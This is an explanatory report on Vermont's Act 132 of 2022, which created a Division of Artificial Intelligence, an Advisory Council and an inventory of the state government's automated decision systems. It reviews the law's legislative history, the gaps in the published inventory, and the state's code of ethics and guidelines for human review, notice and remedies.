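# Vermont's Act 132 of 2022: the Division of Artificial Intelligence, its Advisory Council and the state's AI inventory

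## What the 2022 law set up, and why

Act 132 of 2022, which took effect on July 1, 2022, is a Vermont law on the use and oversight of artificial intelligence in state government. It set up a Division of Artificial Intelligence inside the Agency of Digital Services (ADS), which runs information technology for the state's executive branch, and an Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council to advise the Division's director. It also ordered ADS to create an inventory of automated decision systems, which are broadly any software that uses data to make or support a government decision. The Act covers only what the state develops, uses or buys, and sets no rules for private companies.

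### The Task Force and the first bills

The law goes back to 2017, when Brian Cina, a state representative from Burlington, proposed a commission on AI policy. In 2018 the House took up a smaller proposal, a task force that would study AI for a year (VTDigger, 2018). Robin Chesnut-Tangerman, a member of the House Committee on Energy and Technology, said legislators first had "to know whether we need to be regulating" AI.

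Act 137 of 2018 set up the Artificial Intelligence Task Force, which met from September 2018 to January 2020. Its assignment, as Yantachka (2022) told constituents in *Legislative Report 1/22/2022*, covered the growth of Vermont's technology markets, the use of AI in state government, and state regulation of the field. Legislators later copied the Task Force's main conclusions into the findings that open their bill, as in the Vermont General Assembly's *Draft No. 1.6* (2022). The Task Force saw large opportunities for economic growth and quality of life, and substantial risks of job losses, invasions of privacy and harm to civil liberties. It concluded that states had a role, especially where national and international bodies were not acting, and that a state that did nothing would fall behind its rivals. The findings describe the Task Force's proposals as consistent with Vermont's "limited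 role" in directing how AI develops, and none of the proposals calls for rules on private developers.

Two of the Task Force's recommendations, a permanent commission on AI and a code of ethics to guide it, shaped what followed. Cina put both into a bill within weeks of the final report. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to the Artificial Intelligence Commission and code of ethics* (2020), or H.921, was a one-page "short form" bill with a statement of purpose but no operative text. It went to the House Committee on Energy and Technology on February 11, 2020, and died there, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2020).

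Cina told Government Technology magazine that a request from law enforcement prompted the idea of an inventory of the state's AI systems. Vermont had recently banned police use of facial recognition over concerns about racial justice, and in 2020 law enforcement asked the legislature for an exemption so that investigators could identify victims and offenders in child sex abuse cases. Nobody could tell legislators where else the state was using AI. "There is no inventory that exists," Cina said (Maruri, 2022, *Vermont Bill Could Create a Permanent AI Commission*).

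### H.263 and H.410

In 2021 Cina tried again with two bills. H.263, on the state's development, use and procurement of automated decision systems, reached the House Committee on Energy and Technology on February 16. The Vermont General Assembly's page for the bill, *H.263* (2021), lists six co-sponsors. H.410 followed on March 9, sponsored by Cina, Kevin Christie, Laura Sibilia and Tristan Toleno. Its first version would have created an independent sixteen-member commission.

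The committee heard the two bills together through the spring of 2021. John Dooley and Donna Rizzo, both former members of the Task Force, testified on April 1. The leaders of ADS, including its secretary, John Quinn, and its chief technology officer, Mark Combs, testified a week later. The Vermont General Assembly's *H.410 (Act 132)* (2022) also lists Stephanie Seguino, an economist at the University of Vermont, and Robbie Adler of the company Faraday. Seguino's presentation covered AI's effect on employment, wages and inequality. The files of the Vermont General Assembly's *House Committee on Energy and Technology* also include papers from outside organisations, including the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, the Future of Privacy Forum, and the national association of state chief information officers.

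After that year of testimony, the committee merged the two bills. Cina told Maruri that one bill had aimed to create an index of the AI in state use and the other a code of ethics and responsible use. The merged bill kept both aims and the number H.410 but dropped parts of H.263, which never left committee itself. According to BillTrack50's summary (2021), H.263 would also have set standards and practices for developing, using and buying automated decision systems, and would have treated any discrimination by such a system as an unfair practice. Act 132 instead requires the Division to propose policies on such discrimination.

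### From a commission to an advisory council

By January 2022 the proposed commission had shrunk. In the Vermont General Assembly's *Draft No. 1.5* (2022), dated January 5, it had seven members and sat inside ADS, with the Secretary of Digital Services as chair. The other members were the Secretary of Commerce and Community Development, the Commissioner of Public Safety, the director of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Vermont, a legal expert appointed by the chief justice, a social worker with experience in ethics and human rights, and an academic.

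The Future of Life Institute influenced the next draft. After Representative Lucy Rogers asked the Institute for comments, Brown and Gutierrez (2022) sent suggested wording on January 10 in *Comments on Draft 1.4*. They wanted the state to record the liabilities it might incur from each system and to ask whose goals a vendor's product served. They also wanted the commission's annual report to cover "short or long-term actions" to reduce risk, as well as the advice of national bodies on AI. None of these proposals was in the January 5 draft, but all of them appear in some form in the January 13 draft. Legislators made the question about liabilities part of the commission's review and made conflicts of interest a topic for the commission to study by 2024.

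A second change that week narrowed the inventory. The January 5 draft would have required ADS to record whether each system in the inventory produced recommendations affecting anyone's legal rights, though a marginal note marked the wording as unsettled. In the January 13 version, the Vermont General Assembly moved this question from the inventory to the commission, which would answer it when reviewing the list. Act 132 keeps that arrangement but replaces the commission with the Division, so the Division judges which systems affect people's rights by reviewing what ADS has collected.

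The committee approved the bill that week. The House Committee on Appropriations took it up two months later and amended it, and the House passed it on March 24, 2022. *AI Bill moves to VT Senate*, a release from the consumer group VPIRG, included a statement from Cina calling the vote unanimous. Rogers argued in the same release that AI could save the government money but could also learn a workplace's prejudices. If a racist or sexist culture had kept women and people of color from being promoted, Rogers said, a hiring algorithm might learn to stop hiring them.

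At that point the bill still provided for a commission. The Senate Committee on Government Operations took it up in April and heard many of the same witnesses, along with Mark Hughes of the group Justice for All. The committee then replaced the whole House text with its own, as the opening of the Vermont General Assembly's *Draft No. 2.1* (2022) shows. Instead of a commission, the law that emerged from the Senate set up a Division to do the work and a Council to advise it.

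This redistributed the work without changing enforcement powers. The seven-member commission could only have studied, reviewed and recommended, but its members, including the ACLU's director, would have done so in their own name. The Act gives those tasks to the Division, which answers to the Secretary of Digital Services, and leaves the outside members to comment on them. The outside members did gain in one respect, because the Council elects its own chair, whereas the Secretary would have automatically chaired the commission.

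The Senate passed its version on May 4, and the House accepted it on May 6. The governor received the bill on May 18 and signed it on May 24, according to Plural Policy's *H 410* (2022). BSA, a trade group for software companies, counted 125 state bills on AI and automated decision systems in the 2022 sessions, of which six became law. Most of those six, like Vermont's, set up a body to study the subject.

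### Two definitions

The Act uses two terms that differ in scope. Section 5021 of title 3 of the Vermont statutes defines an "artificial intelligence system" as one that can perceive an environment by acquiring data and then interpret that data in order to act or to imitate intelligent behavior toward a given goal. Such a system may also learn from the effects of its earlier actions. This definition determines which systems the Division's general review covers.

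For the inventory, § 3305 uses the broader term "automated decision system", which means any algorithm, with or without machine learning, that uses data-based analytics to make or support government decisions, judgments or conclusions. The January 2022 drafts defined an algorithm as a computerized procedure made up of steps. A fixed formula that ranks benefit applications by household income would therefore count, even though it does not perceive or learn anything. Yantachka described the bill as a survey of all the software that agencies bought, built or used, from which the committee hoped to learn which programs contained AI and how they affected Vermonters. Letting agencies leave out software they did not regard as AI would have defeated that purpose.

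Although the inventory uses the wider term, that term excludes systems with no link to a decision. An AI program that only transcribes meetings, for instance, might fall within the Division's review but not belong in the inventory.

Section 3305 also divides these systems into two types. A final decision system reaches its result without human intervention, while a support decision system gives information to a person who then decides. ADS must record each system's type, along with details such as its vendor, cost, data and testing for bias. The January 13 draft defined "State" as the agencies, boards and other bodies of the executive branch, which excludes the courts, the legislature and the towns.

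### What the Division must do

The sections on the Division and the Council carried numbers from 5011 upward in the bill's drafts, but in the statute book they are §§ 5021 to 5023. The current text, in the Vermont General Assembly's *Division of Artificial Intelligence*, charges the Division in § 5022 with reviewing the AI systems that state government develops, employs or procures, and names three duties within that:

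- to propose a state code of ethics for AI, which ADS then adopts and which needs an update every year;
- to recommend policies, laws and rules to the legislature;
- to review the inventory, asking whether any system affects the constitutional or legal rights, duties or privileges of a Vermont resident, and what liabilities or risks it might bring upon the state.

Each January 15 the Division must also report to legislative committees. The report must cover how much state government uses AI and how that use affects residents' liberty, finances, livelihood and privacy. It must also set out any policies needed to protect residents' privacy and protect them from unfair discrimination. Section 5022 also calls for policies on security and training, and on whether the state should use or prohibit systems that have shown bias or have not been tested for it.

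Besides these standing duties, the Act set three assignments with deadlines, which the January 2022 drafts had first given to the commission. The code of ethics was due with the January 15, 2023 report. ADS had to finish the inventory earlier, by December 1, 2022 in those drafts, so that it would exist before the code did.

The most demanding assignment, due January 15, 2024, was to recommend a policy on how the state uses automated decision systems and manages their data. Under the January 13 draft, the policy was to settle who may use a system and under what circumstances. It was also to consider whether people affected by a system should receive notice of it, including how to contest the result, and whether the agency could explain its decision in terms a layperson would understand. Other items to consider were appeal, immediate suspension of a system and reversal by a human official.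 The Act requires advice on whether and how to provide these protections, which an affected resident would care about most, but does not grant any of them.

The questions for January 15, 2025 were whether oversight should extend to AI outside state government, whether the body's structure, membership or powers should change, and whether it should cease to exist on a certain date. Legislators thus put off the question of whether to oversee private companies until 2025.

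### The Council, and the limits of the design

The Council began with ten seats. Seven went to the same offices and kinds of expert as on the seven-member commission: the heads of ADS, commerce and public safety, the director of the ACLU of Vermont, an expert in constitutional law, one in ethics and human rights, and one from a university or college. The other three went to more state officials, including the Attorney General and the Executive Director of Racial Equity. Officials may send a designee. Under § 5023 the Council advises the Director on the Division's reviews, works with the Director on public outreach and education, and consults national bodies on AI, a duty that comes from the Future of Life Institute's memo. It could meet at most twelve times through January 2024. The Council was to expire on June 30, 2027, but the legislature moved the date to 2030 when it enlarged the Council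 in 2026. The Division has no end date.

The Division's listed duties are all advisory. It reviews, proposes, recommends and reports. The Act does not let it halt a system that it finds harmful, delay a purchase or fine an agency, and gives it no authority over private firms. The code of ethics takes effect only if ADS adopts it, and any change in the law needs the legislature. The Secretary of Digital Services also appoints the Director, so the official who examines the state's AI systems works for the agency that runs the state's information technology. The Act does provide legislators with information every year that they can act on.

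Gathering this information required staff time, and the legislature provided few resources for it. In January 2022, Cina told Maruri that money might be an obstacle, but argued that oversight would pay for itself by averting "a million-dollar lawsuit". The House drafts that month provided $150,000 from the fund that pays for the state's internal information technology. The Act as passed authorized only the Director's post. ADS had to convert an existing vacancy, without increasing the number of state jobs, and pay for the post out of existing funds.

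## The inventory of automated systems used by state government

The Act ordered ADS to find out which automated decision systems the state was using, and ADS has published its findings five times. The first list, in December 2022, had 11 systems. The latest, in January 2026, has 26. Section 3305, in the Vermont General Assembly's *Automated decision system; State procurement; inventory*, sets out seven groups of facts that ADS must record for every system that state government develops, uses or buys:

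1. its name and vendor;
2. its general capabilities, including foreseeable ones that the agency does not plan to use, whether it can make decisions independently, and how those decisions affect residents;
3. the data it takes in, how the agency collects and processes that data, and the data it is likely to produce;
4. whether an independent third party has tested it for bias, whether it has a known bias, or whether it is untested;
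5. its purpose, including the decisions it makes or supports, whether it is a final or a support decision system, and its intended benefits, with any research on them;
6. how the agency stores the data securely, and whether it means to share the system or the data, with whom and why;
7. its costs (purchase, licenses, staff, legal compliance, auditing and so on), any savings, and its sources of funding, including free products from vendors.

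In § 3303 the Vermont General Assembly also requires ADS to update the inventory each year in its annual report.

### Five lists

Shawn Nailor, then the interim secretary of ADS, sent legislators the first list on December 1, 2022. *Report regarding Inventory of Artificial Intelligence Usage* (Nailor, 2022) described 11 systems. Six were for the state's own computers, networks and logins, two handled documents, two surveyed roads, and one tracked changes in land use from aerial photographs. Every entry was marked "Not tested" in the field for third-party bias tests. Only two entries gave a dollar cost. CrowdStrike Falcon, which looks for signs of intrusion on state computers, was listed at $780,000, and Brainware, which sorts documents and extracts data from them, at $250,000 a year.

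A few weeks later, the Vermont Agency of Digital Services' *ADS Annual Report 2023* (2023) listed the same 11 systems and three more. One turns lidar data (distances measured by laser) into three-dimensional models of the landscape. The other two are security products from Tenable and Palo Alto.

The list grew to 16 entries in the Vermont Agency of Digital Services' *ADS 2024 Annual Report* (2024). ADS combined the three named security products into one entry called "Security Tools" and removed CloudHealth, a program for managing network costs, which was due to be replaced by its rival Cloudability. It added five systems, including the GenTax fraud score and the first tools built on large language models. The agency's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) listed the same 16 but had no separate entry for ChatVT, which was already in use.

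The Vermont Agency of Digital Services' *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists 26 systems, including twelve that were not on the 2025 list. Two systems were removed. CloudHealth, which had been on an earlier list, is among the twelve, and Cloudability is one of the two removed. ADS does not explain whether the state went back to the older product or one of the lists is wrong.

| List | Systems | Final decision systems | Direct impact on residents | "Not tested" for bias | Dollar cost given |
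|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 2 |
| Early 2023 | 14 | 7 | 5 | 14 | 2 |
| January 2024 | 16 | 5 | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| January 2025 | 16 | 5 | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| January 2026 | 26 | 8 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

Concourse's *Vermont IT Status Report & Strategic Plan*, an outside profile of the state's technology dated February 23, 2026, gives a higher total of 37 AI systems in the Division's inventory. It lists the 2025 annual report and a state page on the Council and the Division among its sources, but doesn't attribute the number to either. The 2025 report lists 16 systems, and ADS had published its list of 26 a month before the profile appeared. No published state list supports 37, so 26 is the safer figure.

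### What the systems do

Most of the 26 systems do routine work. At the Agency of Transportation, software from the University of Vermont finds traffic signs in photographs of the road and estimates their locations, and a program from the company Fugro rates the pavement. Staff use the results to decide which signs to replace and which roads to repair. At weigh stations, one system signals truck drivers to pull in or drive past, and another weighs moving trucks, reads their registration numbers and checks for bad tires so that inspectors can choose which trucks to stop. A fifth transportation system generates the audio for training courses.

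Three mapping tools interpret aerial images, lidar and other spatial data. Another three read documents. Six keep the state's computers running and secure. One of these, Okta, determines when someone logging in must give a second proof of identity. The Attorney General's office uses Everlaw to sort evidence and Westlaw's AI research tool to find case law. Emergency medical crews dictate patient records into a product from ImageTrend, and the Department of Human Resources uses a consultant's models to choose health benefits for state employees. GenTax scores tax returns for fraud. The remaining four are writing and search tools: Microsoft's Copilot, the Azure OpenAI service, ChatVT, and a search engine that helps towns find contracts they can reuse after a flood.

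Eight of these are labeled final decision systems: Brainware, Okta, the security tools, the three mapping tools, the audio generator and the weigh-station bypass. That count overstates how much government decision-making the state has automated, because only Okta, the security tools and the weigh-station bypass act on a particular person or vehicle without waiting for an official. According to its entry, the land-cover program makes "final decisions" for the production of maps and for "policy making", but presumably it settles what appears on the map while officials still make the policy.

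ADS is more candid about what might go wrong in the newer entries, which include warnings unlike any in the 2022 entries. It writes that inaccurate patient information "could have a negative effect on patient outcomes" if nobody reviews the ImageTrend record, and that wrong sources from the legal tools could damage the state's case in court.

### Testing for bias

In the 2026 list, 15 of the 26 systems are marked "Not tested" and five "Unknown". Those five include the two legal tools, the ambulance dictation software and the model for employee health benefits. The other six have different answers, none of which mentions a third-party test of the system as Vermont uses it.

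Three of those answers are based on tests of an underlying model or a similar product. For Azure OpenAI and ChatVT, ADS writes that the OpenAI models have been "tested and found to have bias" and refers readers to the state's guidelines on generative AI. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, it cites "numerous tests" and links to one it calls "recent". ADS gave the same link for Bing Copilot in 2024 and 2025, and described the test as recent then too. Bing Copilot summarized web pages, whereas Microsoft 365 Copilot works with an employee's own documents and email.

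The other three answers give even less detail. The entry for the contract search tool lists a "low risk of bias" but cites no test. The answer for the security tools is "Various". The answer for Azure's document reader is about accuracy. It notes that the tool is less reliable with handwriting and poor scans, which could matter to people who fill in forms by hand.

ADS had questioned this field from the start. Nailor argued in 2022 that bias testing is not relevant to every system, a fair point about a program that grades asphalt. The report also noted that a system can pass a test and still produce biased results because of how an agency uses it. It recommended monitoring outcomes continuously, citing advice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. Nailor proposed three new fields: whether monitoring was in place, what it had found, and what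 the agency had done about any problem.

That was a good argument for collecting more information, but the 2026 list has none of the three fields. ADS could have added them without a new law, as it did in 2026 with "System Type", a field that § 3305 does not mention. The inventory has neither the test results that the statute calls for nor the monitoring results that ADS said would be more useful.

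### One entry in full: the GenTax fraud score

GenTax is the entry closest to the concerns behind the Act, because it assesses individual residents. The Agency of Administration uses the system, and its vendor is listed as FAST. According to the Vermont Agency of Digital Services, GenTax is rules-based, meaning that it applies fixed rules written by people and does not learn from data. It is intended to identify fraud risk and "reduce successful fraud".

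GenTax scores the tax information that a filer submits and recommends returns for further investigation. If the score indicates potential fraud, the system holds the return. The state manages the data and does not plan to share it.

ADS changed its description of what happens next from "holds for human review" in the 2024 and 2025 entries to "holds for later processing" in 2026. The system still counts as a support decision system, so a person presumably still decides whether a return is fraudulent, but ADS no longer mentions one when describing the hold. ADS also changed the bias field from "Unknown" to "Not tested", which is clearer.

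ADS classes GenTax's effect on residents as "Indirect". The inventory does not define the term, but ADS probably chose it because GenTax only advises and an official makes the finding of fraud. The label fits the finding better than the hold, because the return is held before anyone has judged it, and a filer who is owed a refund would presumably wait longer for it. Okta's impact is classed as "Direct" because it sometimes asks people for an extra login step, though a held tax return is ordinarily a greater burden.

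The entry leaves out most of what a legislator would need to judge the system, including the number of returns GenTax flags each year, the share that prove fraudulent, how long a hold lasts, and whether the filer learns the reason. Section 3305 does not require this information, except perhaps under "data or research" on the benefits, and ADS has supplied none there. The field for capabilities outside the current use contains only "nan", which some software prints for an empty cell. The same placeholder appears in four other entries, which suggests that nobody checked the list closely before it went to the legislature.

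### Missing costs and changed labels

The inventory is least complete on fiscal information. In early 2023 the Vermont Agency of Digital Services told legislators that cost information was "still being gathered" and would be more complete in future reports. It repeated that sentence in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The two dollar figures from 2022 appeared again in early 2023. Since January 2024 the individual entries have had no cost, savings or funding fields, although the key at the front of the list still defines them.

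Nailor listed Brainware at $250,000 a year in 2022 and described its capabilities as "Not yet in use". The January 2026 entry still reads "Not yet in use" but no longer gives a cost, so a legislator cannot tell from the inventory whether Vermont has spent three years paying for software that it does not use. The state can evidently report some costs, since the 2026 annual report gives a figure of around $1 per user for ChatVT, though outside the inventory.

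The merged security entry is easier to defend. Since 2024 ADS has withheld the names and details of these products "to preserve the integrity" of the state's defenses, and a public list could well help an attacker. But § 3305 makes no exception for security products, and the merged entry doesn't show how many there are, so all the totals since 2024 are minimums. The earlier reports, which are still public, name CrowdStrike, Tenable and Palo Alto.

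In January 2024 ADS also changed the listed impact on Vermonters of the road-sign, pavement, land-cover and lidar systems from "Direct" to "Indirect". The old entries were inconsistent, since they paired "Direct" with a description of the impact that read "None", and it is reasonable to call a sign survey indirect when staff decide which signs to replace. ADS listed the impact of the security products as direct in their merged entry, though it had listed them individually as having an indirect impact or none.

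The new labels affected how outsiders read the list. The Vermont Technology Alliance's *What Does Vermont's Public AI Inventory Reveal?*, which summarizes a review by Government Technology magazine, reported that only two sets of tools had a direct impact on citizens. The count from the previous year's list would have been five, although Vermont's use of these systems had hardly changed in that respect. ADS published no definition that readers could use to check either count.

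Since 2024, ADS has also left out of its entries the answer to the statute's question of whether a system is or may be "used for independent decision-making powers". In 2022 the answer was "Yes" for all 11 systems, including a program that only recommends settings. Nailor objected that the answer would always be yes, because making some kind of decision is what AI systems are for. The report proposed asking whether a system could take independent action and what it could decide, which would have separated a program that disables a computer from one that suggests disabling it. The legislature did not change the wording. The distinction between final and support decision systems provides only part of the missing information.

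### What the lists leave out

The inventory's completeness depends on which systems ADS learns about. ADS describes it as the systems "currently identified" by the Division. Section 3305 makes ADS alone responsible for the review. It does not require other agencies to report their systems, and it sets no penalty for omissions. In 2025, ADS introduced an AI disclosure for state purchasing, which should help it find new products but will help less with software that agencies already own.

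ADS also wanted a shorter list. In 2022 Nailor recommended limiting the inventory to AI, arguing that the statutory term covers "numerous apps, algorithms, spreadsheets, and personal productivity tools" that pose little risk. The report proposed leaving out common products such as spam filters and phone assistants unless they posed a risk to the state or Vermonters, and its own list already omitted them.

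Leaving spreadsheets out of the inventory is practical because listing them would tell readers little, but simple systems can have serious effects. ADS classifies only 15 of the 26 systems in the 2026 list as AI. It classifies four others as rules-based, including GenTax and the weigh-station bypass, which are two of the systems that act most directly on individuals. A list limited to AI might have omitted both.

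The legislature has not adopted the narrower scope, and the "System Type" field suggests that ADS now accepts the wider one. It is less clear how thoroughly ADS has searched for rules-based systems. Three of the four on the list were already there in 2024, so the 2026 update added only one.

The inventory is supposed to include systems that the state is still developing or buying, but it omits two large projects described elsewhere in the same document. The Vermont Agency of Digital Services reports that the state's most expensive technology project is a new eligibility and enrollment system at the Agency of Human Services, with an estimated $112.1 million in implementation costs. A replacement for the unemployment insurance system will cost an estimated $30.7 million. Both may fall outside the inventory's definition, depending on how they work, but software that helps decide who receives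 public benefits is an obvious candidate. The annual report also mentions "dozens of AI pilots within state agencies", far more than the inventory lists.

No entry names the Department of Public Safety, which includes the state police, even though a request from law enforcement gave Brian Cina the idea for the inventory. The department may use no such system of its own, may share a product listed under "Multiple" agencies, or may have a system that ADS has not identified. A reader cannot tell which is true because the inventory does not record which agencies ADS asked or which reported having none.

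### H.752, a bill to strengthen the inventory

In January 2026 two representatives, Monique Priestley and Laura Sibilia, proposed to add to the inventory and to attach a consequence to it. Their bill, H.752, is the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to the Agency of Digital Services* (2026). It would have required five further kinds of information about each system:

- foreseeable misuse, and any safeguards against it;
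- risks to public health or safety;
- cybersecurity weaknesses and privacy risks;
- the sensitive personal data that the system needs, and any control people have over their own data;
- any procedure for notifying the people it affects.

The bill would also have required ADS to ask an agency in writing to stop using a system if the inventory process showed that the system produced biased results, carried unreasonable safety risks, was likely to be misused without proper safeguards, or failed to protect personal data. An agency could have refused, since the bill gave ADS no power to order a shutdown, but each annual report would have described the requests, so the legislature would have known about the dispute.

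Its effect would have depended on the quality of the inventory. ADS can hardly find that a system produces biased results when the bias field reads "Not tested" or "Unknown", as it does for 20 of the 26 systems. The systems most likely to prompt a request might have been ChatVT and Azure OpenAI, because their entries report bias in the underlying models. ADS built ChatVT, so it could have had to decide whether to send a request to its own staff.

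The House referred H.752 to its Committee on Energy and Digital Infrastructure on January 22, 2026, according to BillTrack50. The bill did not become law. The Vermont General Assembly's online statutes, now updated through the 2026 session, show no amendment to § 3305 since Act 132 created it. The two-year session has ended, so supporters would have to reintroduce the proposal in 2027.

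## The code of ethics and the rules for using AI in state government

Vermont has three main documents on how state government may use AI: a 2023 code of ethics, January 2024 guidelines on running AI systems and managing their data, and 2024 guidance for employees who use generative AI. The January 2024 guidelines are the most specific. Under them, a system should make a decision without a person only if the decision is lawful and reversible, and an error would have a small, temporary effect. These guidelines are recommendations, and the state has published little about whether agencies follow them.

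### The code of ethics

The Act set a deadline of January 15, 2023, for the code. The Council had a draft that month, according to Raiche (2023), the ADS official who later became the state's chief data and AI officer. The Vermont Artificial Intelligence Council's *State of Vermont Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* (2023) is dated September 21, eight months after the deadline.

The code sets minimum requirements for the AI systems the state uses. Its stated aims are to improve services and to keep Vermont a leader in the "thoughtful application" of AI in government. *AI Council Update*, a 2025 presentation to legislators by Xusana Davis, the Council's chair, and Raiche, describes the code as a vision for "human-centered" use. The code gives agencies a framework for telling appropriate uses of AI from inappropriate ones, and it describes the characteristics of a good system and the outcomes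 an agency should consider when assessing one. Davis and Raiche call the state's general approach "power tool", which presumably means that a person stays in charge of the tool and answers for the work.

The code separates direct impact systems, whose decisions directly affect services to Vermonters or their freedoms, from indirect ones. The Council thought both kinds were prone to similar problems, but that direct impact systems deserve more scrutiny, both before and after an agency starts using them, in proportion to their possible effects on people. A simple formula that could cut off a benefit would therefore need closer review than an advanced language model that edits memos.

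A system wrongly classed as indirect would therefore get too little scrutiny. This may have happened to the GenTax fraud score if the inventory's "Indirect" label follows the code's definition. ADS does not say whether it does. Holding a tax return arguably affects a service directly, which would call for the higher level of scrutiny under the code.

Section 5022 requires the state to update the code every year, but there is little sign that it has done so. *Vermont AI Governance & 2025 Council Report Overview* (Combs and Raiche, May 2025) recommended that the state "continue refining" the code. Four months later, Davis and Raiche still listed only the 2023 code among the Council's products, and ADS mentioned no revision in its account of 2025. The two documents from 2024 build on the code by adding guidance on particular uses, but they do not replace a yearly review of its principles.

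The law also called for a policy on vendors' conflicts of interest. Raiche's presentation in February 2023 listed a combined "Draft Ethics and Conflict of Interest Policy", but the title of the September document mentions only ethics, and Davis and Raiche's 2025 list includes no separate policy on conflicts. Conflicts still matter for some purchases, such as the consultant's models that the Department of Human Resources uses to compare health plans for state employees. The department would want to know whether the consultant earns anything from those plans, but the inventory has no field for that information.

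### Approval, testing and human review

The January 2024 guidelines were written in response to the Act's request for a policy on automated decision systems. They require an agency to get the Division's approval to use a system. The system must go through technical tests, which can show whether it works as intended, and an impact assessment, which covers how its use would affect people. Davis and Raiche write that the guidelines also include a risk management strategy and a monitoring plan.

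The guidelines also call for audits that compare results across subgroups, because an average can hide a serious problem. A system that is right in 95% of all cases could be right 97% of the time for nine-tenths of the population and only 77% of the time for the remaining tenth. Such audits are harder in a small state. If a system handles 500 cases a year and a group accounts for ten of them, a single mistake changes that group's error rate by ten percentage points, so the auditor cannot easily tell bias from chance.

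For support decision systems, the guidelines require a human reviewer to do more than approve whatever the software recommends. For example, the Vermont Agency of Digital Services says that when a roadside system screens trucks for inspection, the site coordinator reviews its data, verifies it on contact with the truck, and only then decides whether to inspect.

Other systems are less clear-cut. ADS warns that Azure's document reader could lead the state to collect wrong information if nobody checks its output, and calls that risk "use-case dependent". ChatVT's classification is also uncertain. The inventory lists the chatbot as a support system for "Content Development", but elsewhere in the same 2026 report ADS credits it with resolving 15% of service desk incidents "without human intervention", which is close to the statute's definition of a final decision system. Most help with computer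 problems would probably meet the conditions for automatic decisions, but the classification still determines which of the guidelines' safeguards apply.

### The three conditions applied to a weigh-station bypass

A final decision system must meet all three conditions: its decisions must be reversible, they must be lawful, and a wrong decision must have only a small and temporary effect. The DriveWyze weigh-station bypass, which ADS lists as a final decision system, can illustrate how these conditions might work. The reasoning below is the author's, not an assessment by the state.

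Trucking companies choose whether to register for the program. About a mile before an open weigh station, a registered driver's phone crosses a virtual boundary, which triggers a query to a central database of carriers' safety records. The result goes to a state platform, and the driver receives a message to pull in or drive past. The message depends on the company's safety rating or on a preset percentage of trucks to call in. People set these parameters, and the software applies them without waiting for an inspector.

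An inspector can presumably reverse an instruction to pull in just by sending the truck on its way, but a mistaken bypass is harder to correct. Inspectors can see the safety ratings of approaching trucks, but a truck going 60 miles an hour covers the last mile in a minute, and after that someone would have to stop it on the road.

The system probably meets the second condition, since choosing which trucks to inspect is ordinary government work and companies join voluntarily. But the inventory entry cites no legal authority for the selection criteria, and nobody has tested the system for bias. An assessor would want to know how it treats a new or small company whose safety record is limited because it has had few inspections.

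The third condition is the most difficult. A truck that pulls in without needing to loses some time and fuel, but one that wrongly gets a bypass might have bad brakes. The safety rating would not show this, because it describes the company's record, not the truck's condition that day. Most such mistakes would do no harm, but the harm from a crash would be serious and lasting.

A good reply to this objection is that weigh stations are not always open, so a mistaken bypass exposes other drivers to a risk they already face whenever the station is closed. The system may also help inspectors catch more dangerous trucks overall, because it spares them from screening companies with good records. So whether it passes depends on whether the assessor judges it by its worst single mistake or against the practice it replaced. The comparison with the earlier practice seems fairer for a safety program,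 but it requires figures on how many violations inspectors found before and after the change, and the entry has none.

The assessor would also have to consider later uses of the data. DriveWyze collects data around the clock, even when the weigh stations are closed, and ADS notes that this helps track violations and target enforcement. A record that influences future enforcement can affect a company for much longer than the inconvenience of being called into a weigh station.

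### Remedies for a faulty system

ADS described its remedies for faulty systems in December 2022, and the 2024 guidelines repeat them. Nailor divided them into changes before the AI does its work, changes afterwards, and changes to the AI itself. The right choice depends on how complex the process is and how serious and frequent the problem is. An agency may need several at once.

The mildest remedy is to change what goes into the system. For example, if software behaves unexpectedly for counties with small populations, the agency could replace the name of every county except Chittenden, the state's most populous, with "Rest of Vermont". If the problem affects families with more than four children, staff could handle those cases by hand instead.

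Merging the counties would stop the system from treating a small county differently because of its name. But other information, such as income or distance from a hospital, might still put that county's residents at a disadvantage, and an auditor who saw only "Rest of Vermont" could not measure that disadvantage. An agency that merged counties would need to keep the original county in its own records.

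Changes made after the AI produces its output suit problems that appear only occasionally. An agency can run an automated check for known errors, have an employee review the riskier cases, or create an easy way to appeal. In Nailor's example, a caseworker appeals when the reason for a decision does not match the case history. This is a sensible check, but it depends on the caseworker noticing the mistake, and the family is not involved.

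If neither approach is enough, the agency can retrain the system with more examples or redesign it. The last resort is to retire all or part of it, which Nailor recommended considering if continued use would do significant harm or "erode trust in government institutions". The Act had also called for advice on suspending a system immediately. Suspension is useful because, unlike retraining, it doesn't require the agency to know what went wrong first. The Division has no power to halt a system, so the agency using it would normally have to make that decision.

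### Notice and appeal

The guidelines include a standard notice for AI systems that make decisions. Davis and Raiche compare the notice to a "nutrition label", and the Council illustrated it with a hypothetical case in which the state denies someone a license discount.

Without notice, the applicant might assume that an employee had read the application and found a good reason to refuse it. Under the protections the Act asked about, the state would tell the applicant that software was involved, what led to the refusal, and how to get a person to reconsider it.

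A standard label can provide only part of this. It can describe the system's purpose and data in the same words for everyone, but the applicant also needs to know which fact decided the case, such as a wrong date of birth, in order to correct it. For a rules-based system, the agency can usually find that fact by checking which rule applied. Finding it is much harder with a model that has learned patterns from data.

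It is also unclear what a resident could do if an agency ignored the guidelines. In February 2023 Raiche's list of "open questions" about the Council's authority included remedies for Vermonters harmed by AI that did not comply with the ethics policy. Nailor's measures repair the system and may lead to a corrected decision, but they do not give the person compensation or a right to a hearing. The Vermont General Assembly has not added a right to notice, a hearing or an appeal to the chapter on the Division.

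### Vendors

Much of the state's AI comes from private companies, so the Division needs their cooperation to assess it. The guidelines list the information vendors must supply. An agency would struggle to complete an impact assessment without this information, but it is often missing for products the state already uses, as the inventory's "Unknown" entries on bias show.

According to the inventory, the benefits consultant Lockton receives data on state employees and insurance claims, removes identifying details, and uses the data to update models for all its customers. This may be a reasonable exchange for better predictions, but the employees might want to know about it. The vendors of the state's security tools also share combined data to improve protection for other users.

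In 2023, Raiche was still asking whether the ethics policy could apply to vendors and other governments. Contracts are probably the most practical answer, because a company that agrees to provide test results or restrict its use of data is legally bound to do so. ADS already uses contracts this way for privacy, and reports that its new privacy program dealt with hundreds of potential issues through them in 2025.

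### Generative AI and machine translation

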